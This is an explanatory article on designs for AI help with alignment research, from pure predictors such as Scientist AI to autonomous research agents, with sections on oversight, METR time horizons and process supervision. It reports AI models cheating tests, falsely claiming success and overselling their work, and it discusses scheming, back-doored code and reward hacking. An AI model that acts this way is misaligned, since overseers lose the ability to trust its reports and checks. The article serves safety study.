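# Designs for AI-assisted alignment research between pure predictors and fully autonomous agents

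## What lies between a predictor and an autonomous research agent?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of it is experimental. A researcher picks a fault in a language model, thinks of a way to train the fault out, writes and runs the code, and interprets the results. AI systems can take over some or all of these steps. A pure predictor, at one extreme, answers questions with probabilities or explanations and takes no actions, and its training never rewards it for causing an outcome. An autonomous research agent, at the other extreme, chooses its own steps over a long task, acts through software tools and proceeds without a person's approval. Several designs lie between the two, and they differ in which steps they leave to people.

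People want the help mainly because skilled human time is short. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe the older routine for correcting a safety fault: a person identified the risk, defined the behaviour they wanted, built a dataset and trained the model, often several times over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also see human time as the bottleneck, and they put a price on it. Their research agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, against the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. (The $4 covers neither graphics processors nor the hours people spend checking the agents' work.)

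The other reason is the pace of AI development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety work has to keep up. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, described a plan to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it figure out how to align superintelligence. He added that a key part of the job would be to align the automated researcher first. This circularity makes the middle designs appealing, because anyone who must use an AI researcher before alignment is solved has reason to depend on it for as little as possible.

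### The predictor end: Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI, which has no built-in awareness of its own situation and no lasting goals that could steer its actions or plans. Its world model generates theories to explain the available data. Its inference machine takes a question $X$ and a candidate answer $Y$, and returns the probability of $Y$ given $X$.

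Both parts follow Bayes' rule. After the data $D$ come in, the weight of a theory $T$ is proportional to $P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$. The first factor measures how well the theory accounts for the data. The second, the prior, shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory, so that ten extra bits of description cut it by a factor of 1,024. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the theories:

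$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Nobody can compute that sum exactly for an interesting question, so the proposal is to approximate it with a neural network. The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but only one implies that an action is dangerous. Ordinary training may settle on either theory more or less arbitrarily, whereas the average includes both, so the answer still reflects the possible danger.

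Bengio and colleagues argue that their system would be safe because each well-posed query has a single correct probability, so a system that approximates that probability has no room to pick among answers for their effects. Its training objective depends on a fixed dataset, and it carries no memory from one query to the next. It could still contribute to research by holding a distribution over theories and suggesting the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run those experiments, and the results would go back into the data. For safety research in particular, Bengio and colleagues see an advantage over an untrusted agent, which might supply code with back doors that its users cannot find.

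*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of the argument. They prove that, under stated assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Their design depends on a preprocessing stage that records most text as "someone claimed x" and keeps this separate from "x is true", so that the system treats human goals and opinions as evidence to explain. They give requirements for that stage but no finished algorithm. The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by limited data or deliberate misuse by people.

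An unmodified predictor can also become part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have a script carry out each answer, and include the new observations in the next question. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem in both papers. Whether a system counts as a pure predictor therefore depends as much on the software around the model as on the model itself.

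### The agent end: a whole research programme

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe full delegation in order to criticise it. In their sketch, copies of one generation of agent work with human researchers to align the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

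People do a smaller share of the work as the programme proceeds. Early on, they set the targets and assemble the safety assessments, while agents run experiments and build tests. Later, the agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and increasingly write the assessments too. By then, human researchers resemble a funding body that reads reports from its grant holders. The whole chain assumes that the first agent was not scheming.

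### What a designer can restrict

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components. *Intelligence* is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take to change the world; a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have almost none. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others, which a chess program has if it prefers winning to losing, unlike a classifier that simply fits the frequencies in its data. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of lost control, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most of the risk. Scientist AI keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness and minimizes affordances.

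Each component comes in degrees, so intermediate designs are possible. Bengio and colleagues mention weakening an agent by narrowing its knowledge to one field, reducing the scope of its actions, shortening its planning horizon, or having another system check what it proposes. Designers of a research tool have four practical choices.

The first design choice is the training signal. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Process supervision evaluates each step on its merits, so the system has less reason to learn steps that raise the final score but would look wrong to a reviewer. Task length is a separate choice. A short-horizon assistant does one bounded job and returns the result to a person, so a bad plan has little time to unfold. Tools and access determine the system's affordances, meaning what it can affect. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what an agent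 can read, change or reach. It limits only affordances and can't remove them entirely, because people read the system's output and act on it.

The last choice is whether the agent can proceed without permission. Step approval doesn't limit how capable developers can make the agent, but a person or an appointed checker must accept each step before the agent carries it out.

A designer can set these independently, so a strict setting on one is little evidence about the others. An agent that works alone for two days on a sealed machine may be less dangerous than an assistant that does ten-minute jobs but has the password to a company's main computing cluster.

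### One project under seven designs

The differences are easier to see in a single project. The task here is to find a way to fine-tune (further train) a small language model that makes it less sycophantic without harming its abilities. A sycophantic model tends to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false.

Chen and colleagues gave this task to agents, with Qwen3.5-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, as the patient. People chose the benchmarks. For each one, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

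$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A value of 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values across several benchmarks, a measure chosen so that a method with no effect on one benchmark scores zero overall. For example, a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. A method also fails if it clearly lowers the model's results on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) or instruction-following (IFEval).

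Zhang and colleagues automated much the same job with a different system and a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B. On an outside test of sycophancy, the model's failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, went from 52.9% to 52.4%, well within the margin of error. A model can look less sycophantic by never conceding anything, so their data included conversations in which the user was right to correct it. The fix worked poorly on Llama-3.1-8B, where sycophancy fell by only a little over two percentage points on their own tests. That model lost its general abilities so readily that the system spent 85% of the training budget on ordinary data to protect them.

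Under each design, the steps of the sycophancy project would typically fall to the following parties.

| Design | Chooses the question | Proposes the method | Writes the code | Runs it | Interprets the result | Decides the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure predictor | Person | Person, using the predictor's odds for each candidate | Person | Person | Person, using the predictor's odds for rival explanations | Person |
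| Short-horizon assistant | Person | Person, or assistant on request | Assistant, one piece at a time | Person, or assistant as a single job | Person | Person |
| Step-supervised tool | Person | Tool, with its reasoning open to review | Tool | Person or tool | Tool drafts, person judges the steps | Person |
| Sandboxed agent | Person | Agent | Agent | Agent, inside the sandbox | Agent during the run, person at the end | Agent, until its budget runs out |
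| Agent with step approval | Person | Agent, person accepts | Agent | Agent, once a person accepts | Agent and person | Agent proposes, person accepts |
| Agent paired with a predictor | Person | Agent, predictor rates the options | Agent | Agent, unless the predictor's forecast blocks it | Agent, with the predictor's estimate beside it | Agent, within limits the predictor enforces |
| Autonomous research agent | Agent, under a broad mandate | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

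The first column changes only in the last row, but that change matters more than the wording suggests, because whoever chooses the question here also chooses the benchmarks and so decides what counts as sycophancy. The step-supervised tool fits slightly awkwardly in this kind of table because it differs from the others in how people train or judge it, and two tools with the same row could have been trained quite differently.

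Real systems often combine several of these restrictions. Chen and colleagues' agents belong in the sandbox row because they choose their own experiments. They also face a time limit and hidden test data, and an automated monitor must approve their code before training starts. Anthropic's first automated alignment researchers, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each had a sandbox, and an outside server scored their ideas. Scientist AI becomes a mixed design when a predictor decides which of an agent's actions may go ahead.

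### Throughput

A faster system is useful only if research gets finished sooner. Throughput here means the amount of usable research completed per unit of time, counting the time humans spend directing and checking it. It depends on how much work is produced and how much is checked, and one can increase without the other. Suppose an agent produces twenty candidate methods a day and a researcher needs half a day to examine one properly. The researcher can properly check only two a day, and a second agent would double the output without changing that.

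This already happens in practice. Chen and colleagues note that their agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. They therefore make each agent write a short paper on its method before any result exists, and they freeze the text so that nobody can change the explanation afterwards. That makes checking easier, though someone still has to read the papers. Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers become less likely to catch mistakes when they are under pressure to get through a large volume of AI-generated work quickly.

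### Predictability

Predictability is how well overseers can say in advance how a system will behave and how its work may go wrong. It covers three separate questions: what the system will do, what it can affect, and whether its conclusions are right.

A design can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. With a sandboxed agent, overseers may know precisely which files and machines are within reach but have little idea which experiment comes next. Approving each step lets them see what comes next, one step at a time. With a pure predictor, there is almost nothing to ask about actions, but its probabilities can still be wrong. The third question can remain unanswered even when a run goes exactly to plan. The best method in the study by Chen and colleagues had the highest score of roughly 150 attempts, and as they point out, the maximum of many noisy measurements is biased upwards.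 The reported score can therefore be too high even if the agent doesn't cheat and the sandbox doesn't leak.

Sometimes the system's own behaviour is the cause. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The post is based on one person's experience, but developers' own tests found similar behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI for two models released in the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The rates on ordinary work may be much lower.

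Cheating the tests is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for training or evaluation without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In the sycophancy project, an agent could build training data that imitates the style of the benchmark questions. The small model would then avoid sycophancy on anything that looks like a test but remain sycophantic with users everywhere else.

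How easily a reviewer can catch a problem depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing a proof or a working training script, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are troublesome because human judgement of them is systematically flawed, which makes a reviewer's approval weak evidence that the work is correct.

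The sycophancy project raises both a crisp question, whether the benchmark score rose, and a fuzzy one, whether the model will be candid with a distressed or insistent user months after release. A benchmark score can't settle the second. Chen and colleagues picked faults like sycophancy partly because public benchmarks exist for them. They contrast this with work such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, for which no comparable score is available.

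## How much do assistants for short tasks speed up research?

A researcher with a short-horizon assistant stays in charge of the plan and delegates one task at a time, such as searching the literature, writing a function, critiquing a draft, or labeling a batch of data. In the sycophancy project, an assistant might write the training script or label 500 conversations by whether the user was right. The researcher would still decide whether those labels are good enough to train on.

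### Two arguments for small tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observed that writers on superintelligence usually imagine a rational agent that pursues a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking about AI services instead. The forum LessWrong defines a service as a system that produces a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time, whereas an agent may pursue open-ended goals indefinitely. A flexible system of services can be generally intelligent even if no single service is, and the services can include AI research itself. For example, a laboratory could use one component to search papers and another to write code, and neither would need a goal that extends beyond its current task.

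The 2023 post *Cyborgism*, which drew on ideas from the alignment company Conjecture, makes a different case about base models, which are language models trained only to continue text. Base models of that period wandered off topic, lost track of long documents and had a weak grasp of present facts. The post recommends leaving these traits alone and having a person supply the missing direction. It argues that each fix made by engineers who want an agent is also a step towards one that could take control away from people, and that further training narrows the range of ideas a user can get out of the model.

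The post's main example is Loom, an interface that displays many possible continuations of a text as a tree. The user reads the branches, prunes the ones that go wrong and generates more from any promising point. Frequent bad output does little harm because the user needs only the best branch. With practice, the user also learns how the model tends to respond and can steer it more precisely.

These arguments support rather different tools. *Cyborgism* uses an older classification in which a "genie" carries out an order and waits for the next, and an "oracle" answers questions one at a time. Drexler's services look much like genies and oracles. The post treats both as similar to agents, because a system that can carry out any order well needs nearly all the skills an agent needs. If that is right, a coding assistant may be safe to use today even though improving it brings dangerous agents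 closer.

Later events support this worry more than they support the remedy. Between 2022 and 2026, coding tools went from completing a programmer's line of code to working unattended on whole assignments. The claim that language models can't sustain a line of thought has also become much less plausible, as the measurements below show.

### Why short tasks are easier to predict

An assistant asked to write one function can take only a few steps before someone looks at the result. It needs only the files relevant to that function, and a reviewer can compare the code with a request a few sentences long. The remaining risk is that the assistant simply gets the job wrong, and there is a simple model for this.

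The data come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It times human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of that working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $t$ the length of the task, then

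$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

The formula also shows what splitting a job does and doesn't achieve. Take an agent with a horizon of 289 minutes and a project of exactly that length. Cut the project into ten equal tasks, and the agent succeeds at each one 93% of the time. But $0.933^{10}$ is 50% again, so the cutting has gained nothing by itself. The gain comes from the person between the tasks. If she catches every failure and orders a fresh attempt, the whole project takes just under eleven attempts on average, and then it is right. (This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which turns out to be optimistic.)

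### How well the simple model fits

The 289 minutes are METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original suite of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both that figure, 4 hours 49 minutes, and METR's estimate of the 80% horizon. Under Ord's model the 80% horizon follows from the 50% one:

$$t_{80} = h \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.322\,h \approx 93 \text{ minutes}$$

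METR's figure was 27 minutes.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, $k$, to the curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is the old model. With $k$ below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, so the agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the old model predicts. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for humans. The two versions give the following horizons for Opus 4.5.

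| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling rate, $k = 0.6$ | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | none given |

The falling rate gives an estimate closer to 27 minutes, but still far from it. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like $k$, which would have explained the gap, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate placed it with the other agents. Noise may be the reason, since there is little data on any individual model. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work needs 99% reliability. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20.

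A curve of this shape may also arise because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others of the same length, even if the risk per minute doesn't fall on any of them. This possibility matters more to someone handing out short tasks. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It then completes 74% of half-hour tasks and 42% of five-hour tasks. Anyone who fitted a single constant failure rate to the half-hour result would expect about 5% at five hours, and might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate on each task stays constant.

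Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that constant failure rates on tasks of unequal difficulty can produce any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about 9% of its 50% horizon, so the gap between them can't show that its failure rate declines within a task. The same curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

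Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and for five leading models in the older data the evidence was against a falling rate. This result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and in the newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human times. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao personally checked the proofs and results.

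Zhao also reports a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that an agent's repeated attempts at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An assistant that fails at a job will therefore tend to fail at it again, so rerunning it helps less than the eleven-attempt calculation suggested. However, a researcher can learn to expect failures that recur on particular jobs. After a few weeks, she may know that the assistant's plotting code is fine but its statistics need checking.

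Newer models have much longer horizons, and METR struggles to measure them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, increasing the number that last eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours if the failure rate were constant, but only about 90 minutes if the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.5. This difference matters to a researcher deciding how much work to hand over.

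### Measured speed in software work

An assistant can succeed at most of its tasks and still slow its user down, because writing the request, waiting, reading the result and fixing it all take time. The best-known test of this is a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

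Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, though the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

That result is also old for this field. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

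METR considers these numbers an unreliable signal. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are likely to be a lower bound on the true speed-up. Recorded hours were also unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20%, but it uses assumptions deliberately tilted towards large speed-ups to see how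 much the selection could matter.

The developers' reluctance shows that they value the tools, but not how much faster the tools make them, given how badly the 2025 participants judged their own speed.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, measures output instead of time. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. The study wasn't randomised, so developers may have adopted a tool just when they had a lot to build. To guard against that, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a placebo.

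These figures cover three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take an assignment and work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The increase was smaller at each later stage of software development. With all three generations in use, the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

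Autocomplete and the side-by-side agents correspond best to short-task assistance, and their gains shrank just as severely from lines of code to releases. Side-by-side agents raised lines of code by 741%, proposals to merge changes by 65% and releases by 20%. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, including review. In their model, the machine's output and human effort combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If the two inputs have equal weight and start at the same level, doubling the machine's output raises the final output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

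More releases may not mean more value either. In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

The 180% figure and the 19% slowdown are partly compatible. Becker and colleagues measured hours per task for people who knew their projects very well and used tools from early 2025. Demirer and colleagues counted activity across a much broader population and found larger effects among less active developers. A developer with an assistant may also take on work she would otherwise have skipped, which increases her commits without making any one task quicker.

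### From software to alignment research

Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not carry over to other fields. The estimates carry over best when alignment researchers are in effect programmers, writing training scripts, data pipelines and tests. Gains on experimental code may not be bigger than in the mature projects of the 2025 trial, even though such code is often new and short-lived. In METR's second experiment, the new recruits worked on younger, less mature projects and showed the smaller speed-up, though this is weak evidence because the numbers may be unreliable.

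Programming is also only part of a researcher's job. If it takes up half the week and an assistant halves that time, the same week's work takes three quarters as long, a speed-up of a third. Even instant code would only double the pace. The other half of the week includes choosing the question, waiting for models to train and deciding what the results mean. METR's horizons give little guidance about the last of these because, as Ord points out, a program could score every task in the suite automatically. They don't measure how often an assistant's critique of a safety argument is sound.

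*Cyborgism* describes alignment researchers' experience with assistants but doesn't measure how much they speed up research. In an appendix, a researcher who writes as Janus describes using GPT-3 for hours a day from 2020 onwards and developing a personal workflow around it. The post acknowledges that much of its evidence is anecdotal and that the approach may make no real difference. Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by 39 percentage points, so even sincere accounts of this kind deserve some suspicion.

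METR's design would be fairly easy to apply to safety research. Researchers could list their tasks in advance, randomly choose which ones allow AI, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which tasks allowed it. They would measure output by the number of findings that survive this review, because counting experiments would repeat the mistake of counting commits.

### Can safe parts make a bad whole?

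If bounded services together can do whatever a general agent can do, as Drexler suggests, then bounding each service doesn't bound the system. A similar worry applies to a research project that a person assembles from dozens of short tasks, even if each task is harmless and appears correct.

Part of the problem is that errors accumulate across tasks. In the ten-task project, about 7% of attempts fail. If the reviewer catches 70% of the failures and orders new, independent attempts, about 2% of the pieces she accepts will still be flawed. The chance that at least one of the ten is flawed is 19%, and one may be enough to spoil the conclusion.

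Other faults come from how the pieces fit together, so reviewing each piece separately won't find them. In the sycophancy project, an assistant might write the test questions, label the training conversations and grade the trained model's answers as separate tasks on different days. If it mistakes polite hedging for candour, it will probably do so in all three. The labels, training and grades will then be consistent with one another, and each piece will look reasonable, so the model will get an excellent score even though it still flatters its users.

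Unlike an automatic chain of services, the researcher knows what the project is for, so she can guard against shared errors by giving the grading to a different model or reading fifty answers herself. But she will only look for a shared error if she suspects one, and short tasks don't make her more suspicious. They do limit how far a mistake can spread before somebody has a chance to notice it.

The defence also depends on the researcher actually making the plan. *Cyborgism* acknowledges that a system with a human in the loop may not get its direction from the human. A researcher who asks the assistant what to do next and accepts every suggestion contributes little to the direction of the work, however short the tasks are. The post illustrates the temptation to hand over direction with a missile designer who has refined the shape and the aiming system as far as they will go. The next big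 gain in accuracy comes from a computer that lets the missile steer itself. Research tools create the same temptation, because a record of a researcher's choices between tasks is the data a developer would want for training a system to make those choices without her.

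## What changes when a research tool is supervised on its steps instead of its results?

A record of a researcher's choices would let a developer supervise a tool on its steps as well as its results. People use the term "process supervision" for three ideas. Some mean a tool built from steps that a person can inspect. Others mean a training reward for each correct step, normally added to a reward for the result. A third, more recent idea is to stop later rewards from shaping how the tool takes earlier steps.

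In the sycophancy project, the inspectable tool would have separate parts for writing conversations, labelling them and grading the trained model, and a person could check each part's work. A step reward would credit a sound labelling rule even if the later benchmark score was disappointing. Under the more recent proposal, training would not reward the tool for writing easy test questions that later make its own method look good.

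### Tools built from inspectable steps

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case for supervising research tools on their steps while at Ought, the research organisation that developed the literature review assistant Elicit. They point out that people often trust a result because they trust the process behind it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, although they had no track record of similar telescopes to judge by.

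Literature reviews work in much the same way. Someone wondering whether iron supplements would help her might first decide which supplement and which benefit to ask about, then search for papers. She checks whether each study addresses her question in people like her, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest, or broadens the question if none are left. If a tool follows this procedure, a reader who doubts its answer can look up a discarded study and see which test it failed. The reader can't do this with a neural network that learned only from readers' ratings of finished answers.

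To build a tool that is supervised on its steps, designers must divide a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, an approach known as factored cognition. They can then train each part on human examples or feedback. This design resembles Drexler's AI services, although Ought places those halfway between supervising steps and supervising results, because each service has a clear role but learns from outcomes.

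Ought expects supervising steps to have two benefits. First, it allows training on work such as AI policy or alignment research, where results take too long to arrive for anyone to collect enough of them to train on. People can judge the individual steps now. Second, a tool that never trains on an outcome measure isn't rewarded for gaming one. Ought even calls this kind of supervision safe by construction.

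Supervising a tool on its steps makes it easier to check only if each part keeps doing what its label suggests, and Ought concedes that there will be pressure against this. A developer can almost always do better on any single metric by adjusting all the parts together to improve it, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a program that learned Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the game, but the component is trained only to help pick winning moves, so it need not represent the game in a way a person could follow. By the time Ought was writing, computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to end-to-end training, and the structured systems could no longer compete on standard benchmarks. The developer of a tool made of readable steps will therefore be tempted to retrain it in a way that makes it harder to check.

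### Rewarding correct steps in training

Training can also reward steps directly. Uesato and colleagues proposed this for mathematical word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues developed it further in 2023. Usually, a second model, called a process reward model, scores each step of the first model's work. This improved results in mathematics, but people had to label the steps, which is slow and expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common substitute for human labels, which is to run the solver many times from a given step and see how often it reaches the right answer. This takes a lot of computing, and it can rate a faulty step as good because a solver sometimes recovers from a mistake.

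One reason to want step labels at all is that a final result is weak evidence about an early step. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies this problem for factories and for AI reasoning together. In Emadi's model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one by some factor $\eta$ below 1. If the difference has strength $\Delta^2$ at first, only $\Delta^2\eta^d$ remains after $d$ steps, and a learner needs roughly the inverse of that many finished runs to detect it. With $n$ runs, the learner can therefore judge steps from the result alone only up to about

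$$d \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps back. With $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.85$ and 10,000 runs, this distance is 47 steps, and reaching ten steps further takes about five times as many runs. With 150 runs, roughly the number of attempts in the study by Chen and colleagues, it drops to 21. Nobody knows the right value of $\eta$ for alignment research, but finished projects are scarce there, so the limit would apply early.

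The nearest current evidence comes from agents that analyse data. Such an agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) first tested existing process reward models on this work and found two kinds of mistake. The reward models missed silent errors, where the code runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. In one case, the agent reported that it had drawn a risk zone on a map and saved the image, and the reward model accepted the step even though the zone was missing. The reward models also penalised useful exploration. An agent that guesses a column name, gets an error and then looks up the real name has learned something about the file, but the reward models tended to treat the wrong guess as fatal.

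Qiu and colleagues then trained their own judge, DataPRM, which can run code to check a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent can still correct and 0 for an error that ruins the analysis. In the hardest test, each judge had to pick the best of 16 attempts at each problem from the DABStep benchmark. DataPRM's picks were right 40.9% of the time. A majority vote, which uses no judge, was right 38.0% of the time, and a mathematics judge eighteen times DataPRM's size was right 29.1% of the time, so a step judge that works well in one field can be worse than no judge in another.

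Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train an agent. The agent scored 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and 64.84% on TableBench, higher on both than the same model trained on outcomes alone. Outcome-only training stalled after about 200 steps, by which time the model's attempts had become less varied.

These scores support mixing step and outcome rewards. Half of the training reward was the final result and half was the average of the step scores. When DataPRM's verdict on the last step disagreed with the final result, the result replaced the verdict. Emadi points out a weakness of averaging. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the average score will be about 0.99, but the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

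### Steps and results in agent work

In mathematics, checking the steps nearly settles whether the answer is right. The connection is looser in agents' work, and experiments by Fan and colleagues give some idea of how much looser. They trained judges rather than research agents. Each judge reads a complete attempt, reasons about it, marks every step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. Training rewards the judge only for that prediction.

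The judges got better at marking steps anyway, because finding the faulty step helps a judge predict the result. One four-billion-parameter model's score for locating the first error in a mathematical solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On tool-using agents' attempts, its score rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, so it still missed the first error about half the time. The two benchmarks use different measures, so the gains are hard to compare directly. But Fan and colleagues also compared each gain with the judge's improvement at predicting results, and this also showed that less of the improvement carried over to steps in agent work.

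They think this is because agents often fail without taking any clearly wrong step. An agent may never perform a necessary action, gather too little evidence, or explore in an unproductive direction. This is a familiar way for research to fail. In the sycophancy project, the agent could write correct code and report its scores accurately but leave out the conversations in which the user is right. Each step would deserve full marks, so a step judge would have to notice that those conversations were missing.

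One of the judges also shows a danger in relying on outcomes to teach step-checking. As training continued, it kept improving at predicting whether a mathematical solution was right but got worse at locating the error. Fan and colleagues suspect it had learned a shortcut for recognising bad solutions without following the argument.

### MONA: taking later rewards out of earlier choices

Rewarding each step doesn't prevent a tool from using one step to make a later step easier to pass. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, earlier steps also get credit for the rewards that later steps earn. The system therefore learns to take steps that look good to the judge and also set up a high score at the end, even if the set-up is a trick.

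*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposed cutting that connection. They distinguish single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, in which the high score requires at least two steps and no single step is enough. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind.

Suppose the agent is choosing its action at step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest value of

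$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]$$

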